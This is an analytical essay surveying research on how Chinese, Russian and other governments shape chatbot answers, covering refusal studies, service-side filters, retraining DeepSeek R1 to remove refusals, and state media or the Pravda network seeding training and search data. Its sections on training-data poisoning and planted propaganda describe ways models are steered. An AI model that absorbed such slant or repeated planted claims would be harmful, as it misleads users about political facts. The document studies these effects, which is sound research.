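The experiment probably exaggerates how much useful criticism the models block. Every critical request about China opposed a policy of "the Chinese government", whereas the complaints that censors tolerated in 2011 were often about particular cities and their officials. Twelve of the 18 policies concerned elections or civil liberties, which are especially sensitive in China, and a few, such as campaign-finance rules and voter identification, hardly apply there. None of the requests concerned a local abuse, such as a county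 chief seizing a farmer's land. The models might have been more willing to help with complaints of that kind, which Beijing has the most reason to want.

Refusals also often gave way to rewording, so they inconvenience ordinary users more than determined ones.

### How the models deflect in Chinese

Most people in China do not write to a chatbot in English, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese. Organising raised the refusal rate by about as much as it had in English, but the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies shrank from 62 percentage points to 18.

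This is partly because the models deflected more. In Chinese, 23% of their answers to political requests hedged heavily, gave only part of the help or steered the user elsewhere without openly declining, compared with 2% in English. The 23% excludes answers that sent the user to an official channel without giving any help, which counted as refusals. If deflections also count as failures to help, the gap in Chinese rises to 32 points.

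That is only about half the English gap. A request written in Chinese already suggests that the user is in China, so naming a city may add less. The Chinese results also rest on preliminary coding by two AI reviewers. For the English results, human coders checked a sample of 480 answers and found much the same gap between China and foreign democracies as the AI reviewers had.

Deflection could suit the ruler, though it is awkward for the user. If a worker asks a chatbot for help with a public letter about unpaid wages and it sends him to the city's complaints line, the state may learn about the wages without anyone else reading the letter. A flat refusal wouldn't direct him there. But complaints to the city line go to local officials, who may have the most reason to hide them.

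### American models and requests about China

American models also treated China differently, refusing 23% of the requests about it and none of the requests about foreign democracies. Liu and colleagues do not explain this, but safety training may discourage the models from giving help that could get a user arrested.

Judging by the published rates, the American models refused about 45% of requests to organise in China but only one or two of the 144 requests to act alone. So they would almost always help people criticise the Chinese government but would often refuse to help them gather a crowd. This is closer to selective censorship than what the Chinese models did, though probably no American company planned it.

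A separate comparison only weakly supports the idea that Chinese models are unusually strict about politics in general. Liu and colleagues matched 58 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as rigging an election or planning a coup, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity, such as help with hacking. Chinese models refused 89% of the political requests and all of the non-political ones. American models refused 65% of the political requests and 94% of the non-political ones. The gap between the two countries' models was therefore 18 percentage points larger for political requests.

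With only eight models, that could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and 17 of them produce a difference at least as large (p = 0.24). The difference also disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models. Hall, whose test supplied the political requests, had earlier found that DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80% of his direct requests, while Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek refused 79% of theirs. Such results evidently depend heavily on the model version and the wording of the request.

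### Questions about banned people and events

The evidence of a general difference is stronger for questions of fact. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, though they could not always complete that many with Baidu's Ernie Bot.

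When asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answer disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist because no official information in China described him as one. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu assessed. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American range. Models also invent facts about subjects on which they have little data,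 so some of these errors may not be due to censorship.

Pan and Xu then looked for causes of the refusals other than government rules. The Chinese models refused less in English than in Chinese, but the difference was small beside the gap between Chinese and American models. It should have been much larger if the refusals came only from training on decades of censored Chinese writing. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about ordinary regulations. These results suggest that the Chinese companies restricted particular subjects deliberately.

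ChatGLM's low refusal rate fits the explanation that regulation drives refusals, because Pan and Xu tested a version released before China's chatbot rules took effect in August 2023. Its academic origins might also have made it less cautious. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that companies including 360 had improved their software for blocking politically sensitive content, which is further evidence of pressure. Pan and Xu still caution that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

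Pan and Xu's results are also rather old. They wrote the questions in June 2023, three of the four Chinese models date from that year, and the fourth, DeepSeek, is from 2025. The results are better evidence that Chinese companies restricted political facts from early on than of how often current chatbots refuse. Liu and colleagues tested much newer models, but with requests for help rather than factual questions, so the two sets of refusal rates do not show a trend.

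### What is in the model and what is in the service

An agency that wants franker answers from an AI can avoid a hosting company's filters but not the restrictions in the model's weights, so it needs to know which restrictions come from the filters and which from the weights.

Chatbots' answers about a local protest in August 2025 showed the hosting service intervening. Residents of Jiangyou, in Sichuan, protested against the authorities' handling of a bullying case, and police beat some of them. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, then asked several Chinese chatbots about the police in Jiangyou. DeepSeek began to write about the protests, but the whole answer vanished. Baidu's Ernie instantly produced what looked like a prepared statement, which said the claim that police had beaten people was inaccurate because police protect people's lives and property.

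The weights alone probably did not produce either response. A model's training ends before its release, so a copy on someone's own computer has no information about later events unless it can search for them, and it does not receive the company's weekly keyword updates. An online service can search and receive the updates, but the filters still had gaps. Chinese internet users were replacing "Jiangyou" with a similar-sounding word for soy sauce, and both Ernie and Kimi recognized the substitution and gave some information. Kimi also used deleted WeChat articles to answer a question about a car that had driven into a crowd outside a primary school.

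*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's political status and found another sign of filtering by a service. Sensitive questions to Qwen3 Max produced error messages, which suggests that the server intercepted the questions before they reached the model.

Other restrictions are clearly in the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) examined DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and collected 10,030 questions that R1 censors. DeepSeek's earlier V3, which contributed to R1's training, openly censored only 13% of them. R1's later training may have added many of its restrictions, but the comparison favours V3 because the researchers chose questions that R1 censors.

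R1 also seems to retain some of the information it leaves out of its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its answers on 99 heavily censored topics, including protests in Hong Kong and criticism of Xi Jinping. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of the sensitive keywords than the answer did. Reasoning often restates the question, so some difference would appear even without censorship. Still, an analyst who ran R1 privately might learn more from its reasoning than from its answers.

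An agency could also retrain the model. Because R1's weights are public, independent groups have trained it further on factual answers to questions it used to refuse. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), this produced versions that refused fewer political questions and could still reason. The Chinese army or police could presumably do the same, so trained refusals are only a temporary obstacle for a capable agency. A county office with no AI engineers would have to use the model as released.

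### Do political limits make models worse at other work?

There is little sign that political training has made Chinese models worse at science or engineering, which would be a serious loss for a state that wants to lead in AI. *Six misconceptions* describes R1 as strong at mathematics and coding despite its restrictions. Pan told Truex that Chinese models perform very well in many areas, and Roberts agreed that they do so on scientific questions. Retraining R1 to remove its restrictions did not noticeably improve its reasoning, which also suggests that the restrictions had not seriously damaged it.

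Harm is more likely when politics comes up in the middle of another task. *Six misconceptions* reports that R1 may stop reasoning step by step when a request includes a sensitive question. Suppose a ministry asks why a city's factories lost workers, and a strike was one of the causes. A model that mishandled the strike might also analyze wages and housing badly.

Roberts said that when she used DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents, it refused to answer some questions and got others wrong. These failures matter more to the government than DeepSeek's refusal to discuss Mao with a tourist, because courts, prosecutors and ministries work with such documents every day. But this is one researcher's experience, and some of the errors may have had nothing to do with politics. Pan said that nobody knows how often politics disrupts ordinary tasks, either for chatbot users or in the many applications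 that companies have built on Chinese models.

A fair test would give R1 and one of its retrained versions the same administrative work, with and without a passing reference to something politically sensitive. If only the original model did worse when the reference appeared, the political training would be the cause. On present evidence, political limits have done little harm to China's technical work, but they may do some harm in law, history and public administration, where a government needs accurate advice.

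### Whether the state still hears the question

Liu and colleagues argue that China's leaders also lose information when a company's model refuses useful criticism along with requests to organise. Refusing only the requests to organise would let the state keep learning from the criticism. Companies' fear of punishment may explain the extra refusals, but the researchers note that general safety training or slanted data might be responsible instead, and their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

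A complaint can still reach the state when a chatbot refuses to help with it, although the argument assumes that it is lost. If a worker asks for help with a letter about unpaid wages and the chatbot refuses, the company that runs the chatbot has still received the complaint and may know who sent it. This could serve the ruler even better than tolerating public criticism, because he could learn about the unpaid wages without letting workers discover how many others are angry.

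Chinese law provides much of what such a system would need. The central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) cover AI that generates text, images or sound, including chatbots. Companies must review what users type, keep logs, and verify users' real identities, for instance through their phone numbers. When companies find "illegal or negative information", they must keep records and report it to the authorities. "Negative" is broad enough that a company could apply it to a lawful complaint.

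The Chinese central government's later rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures, forbid companies to illegally keep conversations that can identify users, and they require officials who inspect a service to protect users' privacy. But companies must give those inspectors any data they need, and the Ministry of Public Security is one of the agencies that issued the rules. Even a chatbot that runs on the user's own phone may not be private, because the national standard from the Standardization Administration of China calls for such services to keep safety logs that they can upload or export.

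At least one major company keeps the necessary records. DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the company stores users' data in China and keeps what they type for as long as they have an account. The company may share this data with law enforcement and public authorities if it believes in good faith that it needs to. Chatbot companies in other countries reserve similar rights, so the clause shows that authorities could get the data but doesn't establish that they routinely do.

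There is little evidence that the Chinese state actually uses people's conversations with chatbots. In June 2026 China Daily, a state newspaper, reported on a woman surnamed Dong who had used AI to mass-produce sensational stories for money. The police released a screenshot of her prompts to Doubao, in which she had asked for a true story about a brave act. They might have obtained it from ByteDance, which owns Doubao, but they could just as easily have found it on her phone. In 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that police had detained a man accused of inventing a fatal train crash, in what it described as China's first known detention over the use of ChatGPT. The police in that case started from the published article, not from his conversations.

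Both cases concerned published stories, and the police were looking for a culprit. Neither suggests that anyone was reading conversations to find out what the public was unhappy about. A government that did so would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of known cases is not strong evidence that it never happens. Under the reporting rules, however, companies pass on only the conversations they consider illegal or harmful, which are a poor sample for estimating how many people in a province have not been paid.

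Refusals would deprive the state of information even if it had complete access to the logs. Suppose that 1,000 workers in a city who are owed wages ask a chatbot for help every month. If it helps them, each may name his employer, the amount he is owed and the office that turned him away. If it refuses, the log contains little more than his opening question. If 60% of the workers it refuses do not try again, the next month's log would show 400 complaints from the same 1,000 workers, and an analyst in Beijing might report that the problem had more than halved.

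The analyst could partly correct for this by comparing the chatbot's records with petitions or calls to complaint hotlines, but he could not easily account for people who avoided asking because they knew the company had their phone numbers.

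## Whether other governments want the same from AI

China has a ruling party of about 100 million members, an enormous censorship bureaucracy and companies that make some of the world's best AI models. Most other authoritarian governments lack at least one of these, so they may want different things from AI or be unable to get what they want. Russia is the best comparison because it has its own chatbots, outsiders have tested them, and in 2026 it passed a law on the values AI should respect.

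### Rulers who frighten and rulers who persuade

Dictators differ in how they keep people obedient. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that the typical twentieth-century dictator ruled by fear and publicized his violence. Franco's Spain, for example, had a special sentence of strangulation with press coverage. Informational autocrats, a less bloody kind of ruler that has since become common, try to convince citizens that they are competent and public-spirited. They hold elections, manage the media discreetly and hide whatever violence they use. Guriev and Treisman count Vladimir Putin's Russia among these regimes and see Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore as a pioneer. After the Tiananmen Square killings, Lee told the Chinese premier that he had once dealt with students occupying schools by cutting off the water and electricity and waiting.

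Their data cover leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Among those who took power in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% among leaders who took power in the 1970s to 16% among those who did in the 2000s.

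An invented example shows why an informational autocrat should dislike a chatbot that refuses questions. A citizen thinks her president is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. She believes that chatbots refuse 2% of questions about the economy under a competent president, who has little to hide, and 20% under an incompetent one. A single refusal lowers her estimate that he is competent from 50% to 9%. If the chatbot had instead given an answer it would give under either kind of president, such as that growth was slow everywhere that year, her estimate would have stayed at 50%.

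A ruler who relies on persuasion should therefore want a chatbot that answers nearly everything, admits the government's small failings and slants its other answers. A ruler who relies on fear loses much less when a chatbot refuses to answer, because the refusal reminds users that the subject is dangerous. He mainly needs to know who his enemies are, while the persuasive ruler needs to know how popular he is, and can learn this more easily from polls because his citizens are more likely to answer truthfully than those who live in fear.

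What a government wants from AI probably also depends on whether a party or one person rules. A party outlives its leaders and works through many thousands of officials, so it needs written limits that all of them can apply and wants reports on whether they do. A personal ruler depends on a small circle he trusts, so he probably cares less about detailed rules than about who owns the model and who could switch it off or alter it.

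China does not fit neatly into either of the first two groups. The website for Guriev and Treisman's *Spin Dictators*, a later book on the same theory, contrasts Xi Jinping with the persuaders and describes him as a master of "hi tech repression". But China also requires chatbots to answer most questions about its history and political system. A ruler who relied only on fear would have little reason to require this.

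### Russia's test of values

Putin signed Russia's AI law in July 2026, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters and gives special status to two kinds. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, explain that a Russian developer must make every part of a "sovereign" model, while a "national" model may include foreign parts released under an open licence. Both kinds must run in Russian-owned data centres inside the country and comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, which include patriotism and strong families but also human rights and freedoms, so engineers need to be told which ones to apply literally, as they do in China.

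The law favors sovereign and national models but does not ban others, even foreign ones. Developers of sovereign and national models can receive state support, and the government may reserve certain uses for their models, probably starting with the state's own information systems. In August, BFM.ru (2026) reported that the values check would be voluntary but that passing it would make it possible to get state support and government contracts.

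Under this arrangement, the first organisations required to use models that have passed a values test may be government departments, which most need accurate analysis. Many will have time to prepare, because systems already running in March 2027 can keep their existing models until September 2032 if their data stay in Russia.

In August, CNews (2026) reported that officials and companies had agreed that several independent laboratories could run the test. But the draft rules that the digital ministry published in November name only one tester, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. According to the independent broadcaster TV Rain (2026), the federal budget would pay for the tests, and developers would have to disclose a model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access to the model's API. The institute would compare the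 model's answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as judges. The rules would take effect on 1 March 2027.

Unlike a Chinese company, a Russian company could not mark its own answers, so it would have less opportunity to exaggerate its results. But the institute would publish its test tasks and update them no more than once a year. A developer could train a model on the published tasks and pass without changing how it answers anything else. It might also pass by using a filter. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the developers of a model from the state-controlled bank Sber, mentions a "censorship filter" in the model's programming interface. If the institute tests models through such an interface, it will test the filter as well as the weights, whereas the Chinese standard requires the unfiltered model to pass. TV Rain's account of the draft mentions no penalty for refusing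 too often.

Putin warned at a conference on 26 November that a model trained on foreign values suggests those values to millions of people without their noticing and shapes their minds (Kommersant, 2026). He asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material so that models could learn Russian values. He also warned that outsiders might press a button and make everything stop working, or secretly use a program for their own ends.

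The speech and the law fit both predictions fairly well. Putin worries about what AI persuades people to believe, and the law is far more specific about who owns the model and its data centres than about what the model may say. But a government could want Russian ownership without fearing betrayal. Putin reminded his audience that foreign technology companies left Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and an elected government that had lost its suppliers might write similar rules. The law's first version had a "trusted" category with stricter requirements, according to Meduza (2026). Large Russian companies criticised that version, so the final text may partly reflect their interests.

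### Silence or the official line

Russian chatbots have not always behaved as an informational autocrat would want. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models to requests for information about 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. The models refused 3.3% of requests overall. GigaChat and the technology company Yandex's model, YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian, and they refused most often when the person was born in Russia. Many of their refusals used identical wording for different people, which suggests a separate filter was replacing the models' answers.

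Some Russian officials objected to this silence. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of the president's human rights council, complained that two Russian voice assistants would not answer questions about who Donbas belonged to or what had happened in Bucha, where Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in 2022. He had expected propaganda from ChatGPT, but it gave him both sides' views, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024). Igor Ashmanov, a technology entrepreneur at the same event, thought a child should get only one answer. That month Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for avoiding questions about Ukraine and American sanctions, as The Moscow Times (2024) reported.

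These complaints suggest that the companies were more cautious than the officials wanted, as Chinese companies may be. The officials wanted the assistants to give the Russian position instead of avoiding the question. They were not asking for franker criticism of the government.

By January 2026, Yandex's assistant Alice was repeating Kremlin claims about the war in Ukraine when asked in Russian. Ihor Samokhodskyi, the founder of the research group Policy Genome, asked six chatbots seven questions about false claims concerning the war, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Two people scored the 126 answers. Alice supported the Kremlin's version in six of its seven Russian answers, including the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged, according to Respublica. In English, it mostly refused to answer. Samokhodskyi writes that Alice also told Russian speakers that Ukraine had started the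 war with Western backing.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that official pressure turned silence into propaganda. There were only seven questions, all about well-known propaganda themes, so a single different answer would change the score by 14 percentage points. The European Union funded the research. Samokhodskyi's *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, which sets out the method, says it does not try to prove intent or causes. Alice may have learned some of its answers from Russian websites. Still, the difference between languages is what one would expect if Yandex had concentrated on its domestic audience.

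Guriev and Treisman's classification of Russia is also older than the full-scale war. Courts have since imprisoned people for what they said about the army, so the government now relies more on fear than it did in 2019. This makes its other sources of information less reliable, because a person who could go to prison for criticising the war may not be frank in Russia's regular opinion polls, in the confidential surveys run by the service that guards the president, or in the televised phone-in where Putin takes questions from the public.

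### Governments that start from someone else's model

Few governments can train a leading model from scratch. A government that can't do so can put a filter between its citizens and a foreign service, but the foreign company keeps the weights and can withdraw the service. Adapting an open-weight model gives the government more control. Its engineers can retrain the model on local writing and approved answers, then run it on their own computers behind their own filter, so the foreign developer can't switch it off or read what users type.

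Russia's "national" category allows developers to adapt foreign models. The law firm Denuo cites the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as examples that businesses already build on. An adapted model will keep whatever the new training does not remove. In the study by Noels and colleagues, Qwen and DeepSeek refused more questions about Chinese figures than about people from elsewhere, so a Russian ministry that used one of them to follow Chinese politics might inherit China's restrictions without noticing. A ruler therefore faces a version of the loyalty–competence trade-off. A wholly domestic model gives foreigners less influence, but it may be much less capable than an adapted one.

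Gulf monarchies have both trained their own models and built on American ones. A research institute owned by Abu Dhabi's government trained the Falcon models and has published many of their weights since 2023. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority built some versions of its Arabic model, ALLaM, on Meta's Llama 2. Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, launched a chatbot based on ALLaM in 2025 and advertised its knowledge of Arabic and Islamic culture. Many people outside the government would also want such a chatbot, since American models have learned mostly from English. Humain's advertising does not show how the model treats criticism of the royal family.

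These are family governments, so the theory predicts that they will care more about ownership than about published rules. Publishing Falcon's weights seems to contradict this, because anyone can retrain a copy to criticise Abu Dhabi. The rulers may value the prestige more than control over copies abroad, and they still control the services that run at home. Gulf rulers have long heard petitions in person at an audience called a majlis. They learn about individual grievances there, but few petitioners would tell a king that he was unpopular.

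Iran's government relies much more on fear, and it also wants a system that outsiders cannot switch off. In 2025 officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform and said it would keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. The government could then keep its own AI services running when it cuts the connection during protests, as it did in January 2026.

Iran also shows that frightened people sometimes answer pollsters honestly. In a confidential survey by a culture ministry research centre, leaked in early 2024, about 73% of respondents wanted to separate religion from the state. The Islamic Republic could therefore learn about opposition to its founding principle without AI, but the finding did not lead it to change that principle.

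### Vietnam and Singapore

Vietnam is the closest match to China, since a communist party rules it and punishes public criticism. Its AI law, which took effect in March 2026, classifies systems by risk, much as the European Union's law does. The law has nothing like China's quotas for questions that chatbots should refuse and answer. Vietnam's limits on political speech come mainly from its cybersecurity legislation, which bans propaganda against the state. Party rule therefore does not always lead to a detailed political test for chatbots. Vietnam may have gone without one because it has fewer large developers to supervise.

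Like Beijing, the Vietnamese leadership wants to know how its local officials behave. Since 2011, people in every province have answered an annual survey, supported by the United Nations, about matters such as bribery and public services, and the provinces' scores are published. The survey gives the leadership information that provincial officials cannot easily alter, and it has no question about whether the party should rule.

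Singapore, where one party has governed since independence in 1965, is a better test of the theory about managed opinion. Its government can order corrections to online statements it considers false, though the original can often stay up beside the correction. Its 2024 guidance on generative AI is voluntary. A government-funded programme has built versions of SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian language model, on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

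A chatbot can also favour a government without refusing to answer any questions, if the government has never published the unflattering figures. For *Closed by Default* (2026), Teo interviewed 21 Singaporean activists, academics and journalists in 2022 about official data. They said that figures on subjects such as vehicle registrations were detailed, but that crime statistics combined different offences or covered years that did not match. Singapore has no official poverty line. Its official measure of inequality leaves out income from assets and much of the non-citizen population, which lets the government claim that inequality has fallen. One academic said that nearly everyone gradually learns not to ask for more data.

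A model trained on these records could truthfully report that inequality had fallen by the official measure. It would need no filter to do this, and an audit that counted refusals would not detect a problem. Volunteers have filled some of the gaps, for instance by mapping 455 migrant workers' deaths between 2000 and 2022, and a model could learn from their work too. Teo's interviews predate ChatGPT and do not concern AI, so the effect on chatbots is an inference. His interviewees are also much more politically active than most Singaporeans.

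Selective publication could also mislead the rulers if ministries withhold from each other what they withhold from the public. But Singapore's leaders can collect figures they do not publish, and they hold regular elections in which opposition parties win some seats. They therefore have less need of AI to find out that they are losing support.

The predictions for these countries are largely untested. Noels and colleagues included no models from the Gulf, Vietnam, Iran or Singapore, and neither did the *AuAu* benchmark of authoritarian tendencies. A rule or an advertisement shows what a government says publicly it wants, which may differ from what it tells developers privately.

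### Elected governments

Elected governments also press developers about political content. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and truthful when people ask for facts. The order contrasts neutrality with favouring "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Contracts must allow the government to charge a company the cost of removing a model that breaks the terms.

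The American order and the Russian law both use government contracts to influence what models say. The Russian law calls for loyalty to particular values, while the American order calls for neutrality. But neutrality is hard to measure, and the order's main example of bias comes from the president's opponents. A company that wants federal contracts could protect itself by training its model to avoid anything that might annoy the administration. Government analysts using that model would get worse advice on those subjects.

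India's government went further in 2024, after Google's chatbot Gemini gave an answer about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. A minister said the answer broke Indian law, and the government soon advised companies to get its permission before releasing unreliable models to the public. Technology companies and investors protested, and the government dropped the permission requirement within about two weeks.

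Companies in democracies sometimes restrict political answers without being ordered to. In the study by Noels and colleagues, Gemini with its default safety filters refused more often than any other Western model, and most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. A high refusal rate about a country's own politicians therefore doesn't prove authoritarian pressure.

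Police and welfare systems show a similar overlap. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems at ten stages, from the first idea to current use. The systems are number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, welfare-fraud software in Amsterdam, the policing platform in Xinjiang, Sfera (a facial-recognition payment system in the Moscow metro) and Lavender (which the Israeli army used to choose targets in Gaza). The researchers found no clear pattern by type of government in the features that enable abuse, though they had expected large differences between democracies and autocracies. American police often gave vague reasons for searching the number-plate records, and Israeli analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds checking each of Lavender's targets. In Moscow, police used Sfera to detain 141 people for protesting.

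The responses to these faults are more revealing. Amsterdam tested its software, found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often, and abandoned it after a series of audits. This was the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled. Journalists exposed the arrests in Moscow, but Sfera continued to expand. A press that reports errors is therefore not enough. Somebody must also have the power to stop the system and a reason to use that power, as a court or an elected council may. Even that does not guarantee a correction, since the American cameras and British vans were also spreading.

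Six systems are too few to show how much checks such as courts and newspapers matter in general, especially when the systems do such different jobs. The researchers looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that prevent them for later work. Their result is good evidence that democracies can build dangerous systems, but it does not show that these checks make no difference.

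Users can also check a chatbot's answer by putting the same question to a rival model. Samokhodskyi's test did this systematically, and an American who distrusts one company's account of an election can do it in a minute. Russians may still do it legally under the 2026 law, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not officially offer their chatbots in Russia. DeepSeek may well be the easiest foreign chatbot for Russians to reach, and it has political limits of its own.

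## How political limits reach users in other countries

A Russian who asks DeepSeek about Xi Jinping runs into limits that the Chinese government set for its own citizens. A state's limits can also affect people who never use its chatbots. Foreign developers may train their models on the state's propaganda or make them cautious about its leaders. And anyone can build a product on a Chinese model whose weights already contain the restrictions.

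### State media in the training text

Language models are trained mostly on text from the public internet, where state media have an advantage. Many independent newspapers charge for their articles, and some have sued AI companies for using them, while state outlets often give theirs away. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much difference this makes, mainly using China as its example. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, who both worked on the paper, had earlier studied how censorship affects AI.

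Researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for similar wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages used to train language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, 3% to 24% matched.

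A developer could not remove most of this text by blocking official websites, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the internet.

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of state media in commercial models. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of these phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages.

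Researchers then tested how such text affects a model. They used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text, and trained copies of it on up to 64,000 more documents. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news with similar dates and topics, and a third on other Chinese web pages. They compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's.

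After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than its original ones almost 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the training had made no difference. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

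This is strong evidence that state media can change a model's answers, but weaker evidence about how much they change commercial models, which train on far more text and go through more elaborate post-training. The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese. Answers in English also changed.

### The same question in two languages

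If Chinese training text mainly affects answers in Chinese, a commercial model should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. When an AI model judged the answers, the figure was 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for the more capable GPT-4o.

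Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries with 6,051 prompts, most of them about 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. Where the press was less free, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or less so.

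The audit cannot establish that state media caused the pattern, because Turkmenistan differs from Norway in many other ways. Online praise for the government from frightened citizens would affect a model in much the same way as official newspapers. The audit also leaves out Russia and Saudi Arabia, whose languages have many speakers elsewhere.

The original tests used models that are now old, but Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper, repeated several of them on current models. He found the same slant, despite improvements in the models and two more years of safety work. Press freedom had a correlation of −0.89 with favourable answers in the local language, and the newer models completed far more of the state-media phrases.

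People who ask in the affected language are the most exposed to this slant. A Norwegian who asks about Turkmenistan in Norwegian will get an answer that draws little on the Turkmen press, but a Turkmen student abroad who asks in Turkmen may get something closer to the official account. The main effect is therefore probably to bring domestic propaganda to emigrants and to citizens who use foreign chatbots, rather than to persuade foreigners.

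### Russian sites aimed at chatbots

Russian influence operations have tried to reach foreigners more directly. The Pravda network consisted of about 150 websites that republished Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned that the sites seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

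Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked four chatbots 13 questions about false Russian claims, repeating each from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim. About 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed, and only four answers used such a site to support a falsehood. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had labelled the claims as disinformation.

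Almost all the citations appeared in answers to very specific questions about claims that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps data voids and conclude that missing information, more than Russian manipulation, explains the citations. But the two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist who invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia creates a subject nobody else has written about, and his own site then best matches any question about it.

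Ordinary state outlets may reach more chatbot users than covert networks. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots on the war in Ukraine in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the 300 answers. These sources included RT, Sputnik and sites linked to intelligence agencies, but only two links led to the Pravda network. State-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

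A direct test of training data also gave mixed results. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that researchers got a language model to reproduce an RT article about biological laboratories almost word for word. They could not do the same with text from Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, although a major web archive used for AI training held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. This suggests that publishing thousands of pages is not enough to make a model memorise them. The operation may still have had an effect, because a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it.

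Planted stories can also reach a chatbot through live web search, without the model being trained on them. The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on 50 claims published by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human-rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. One claim was that Ukraine used dead soldiers in meat products. Miller's *AI Manipulation* puts the sample at 3,000 answers from five models. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers, but in 16.6% they endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated the group's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. OpenAI said its tested model was available only to developers and had since been retired. Mistral said the raw model tested lacked features of its finished product.

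These percentages differ so much partly because the researchers asked different questions. Demos started from stories that the fake group had published, so its 16.6% applies only when a user asks about one of them. It does not measure how often that happens, and few people who ask a chatbot about Ukraine raise subjects as specific as meat products.

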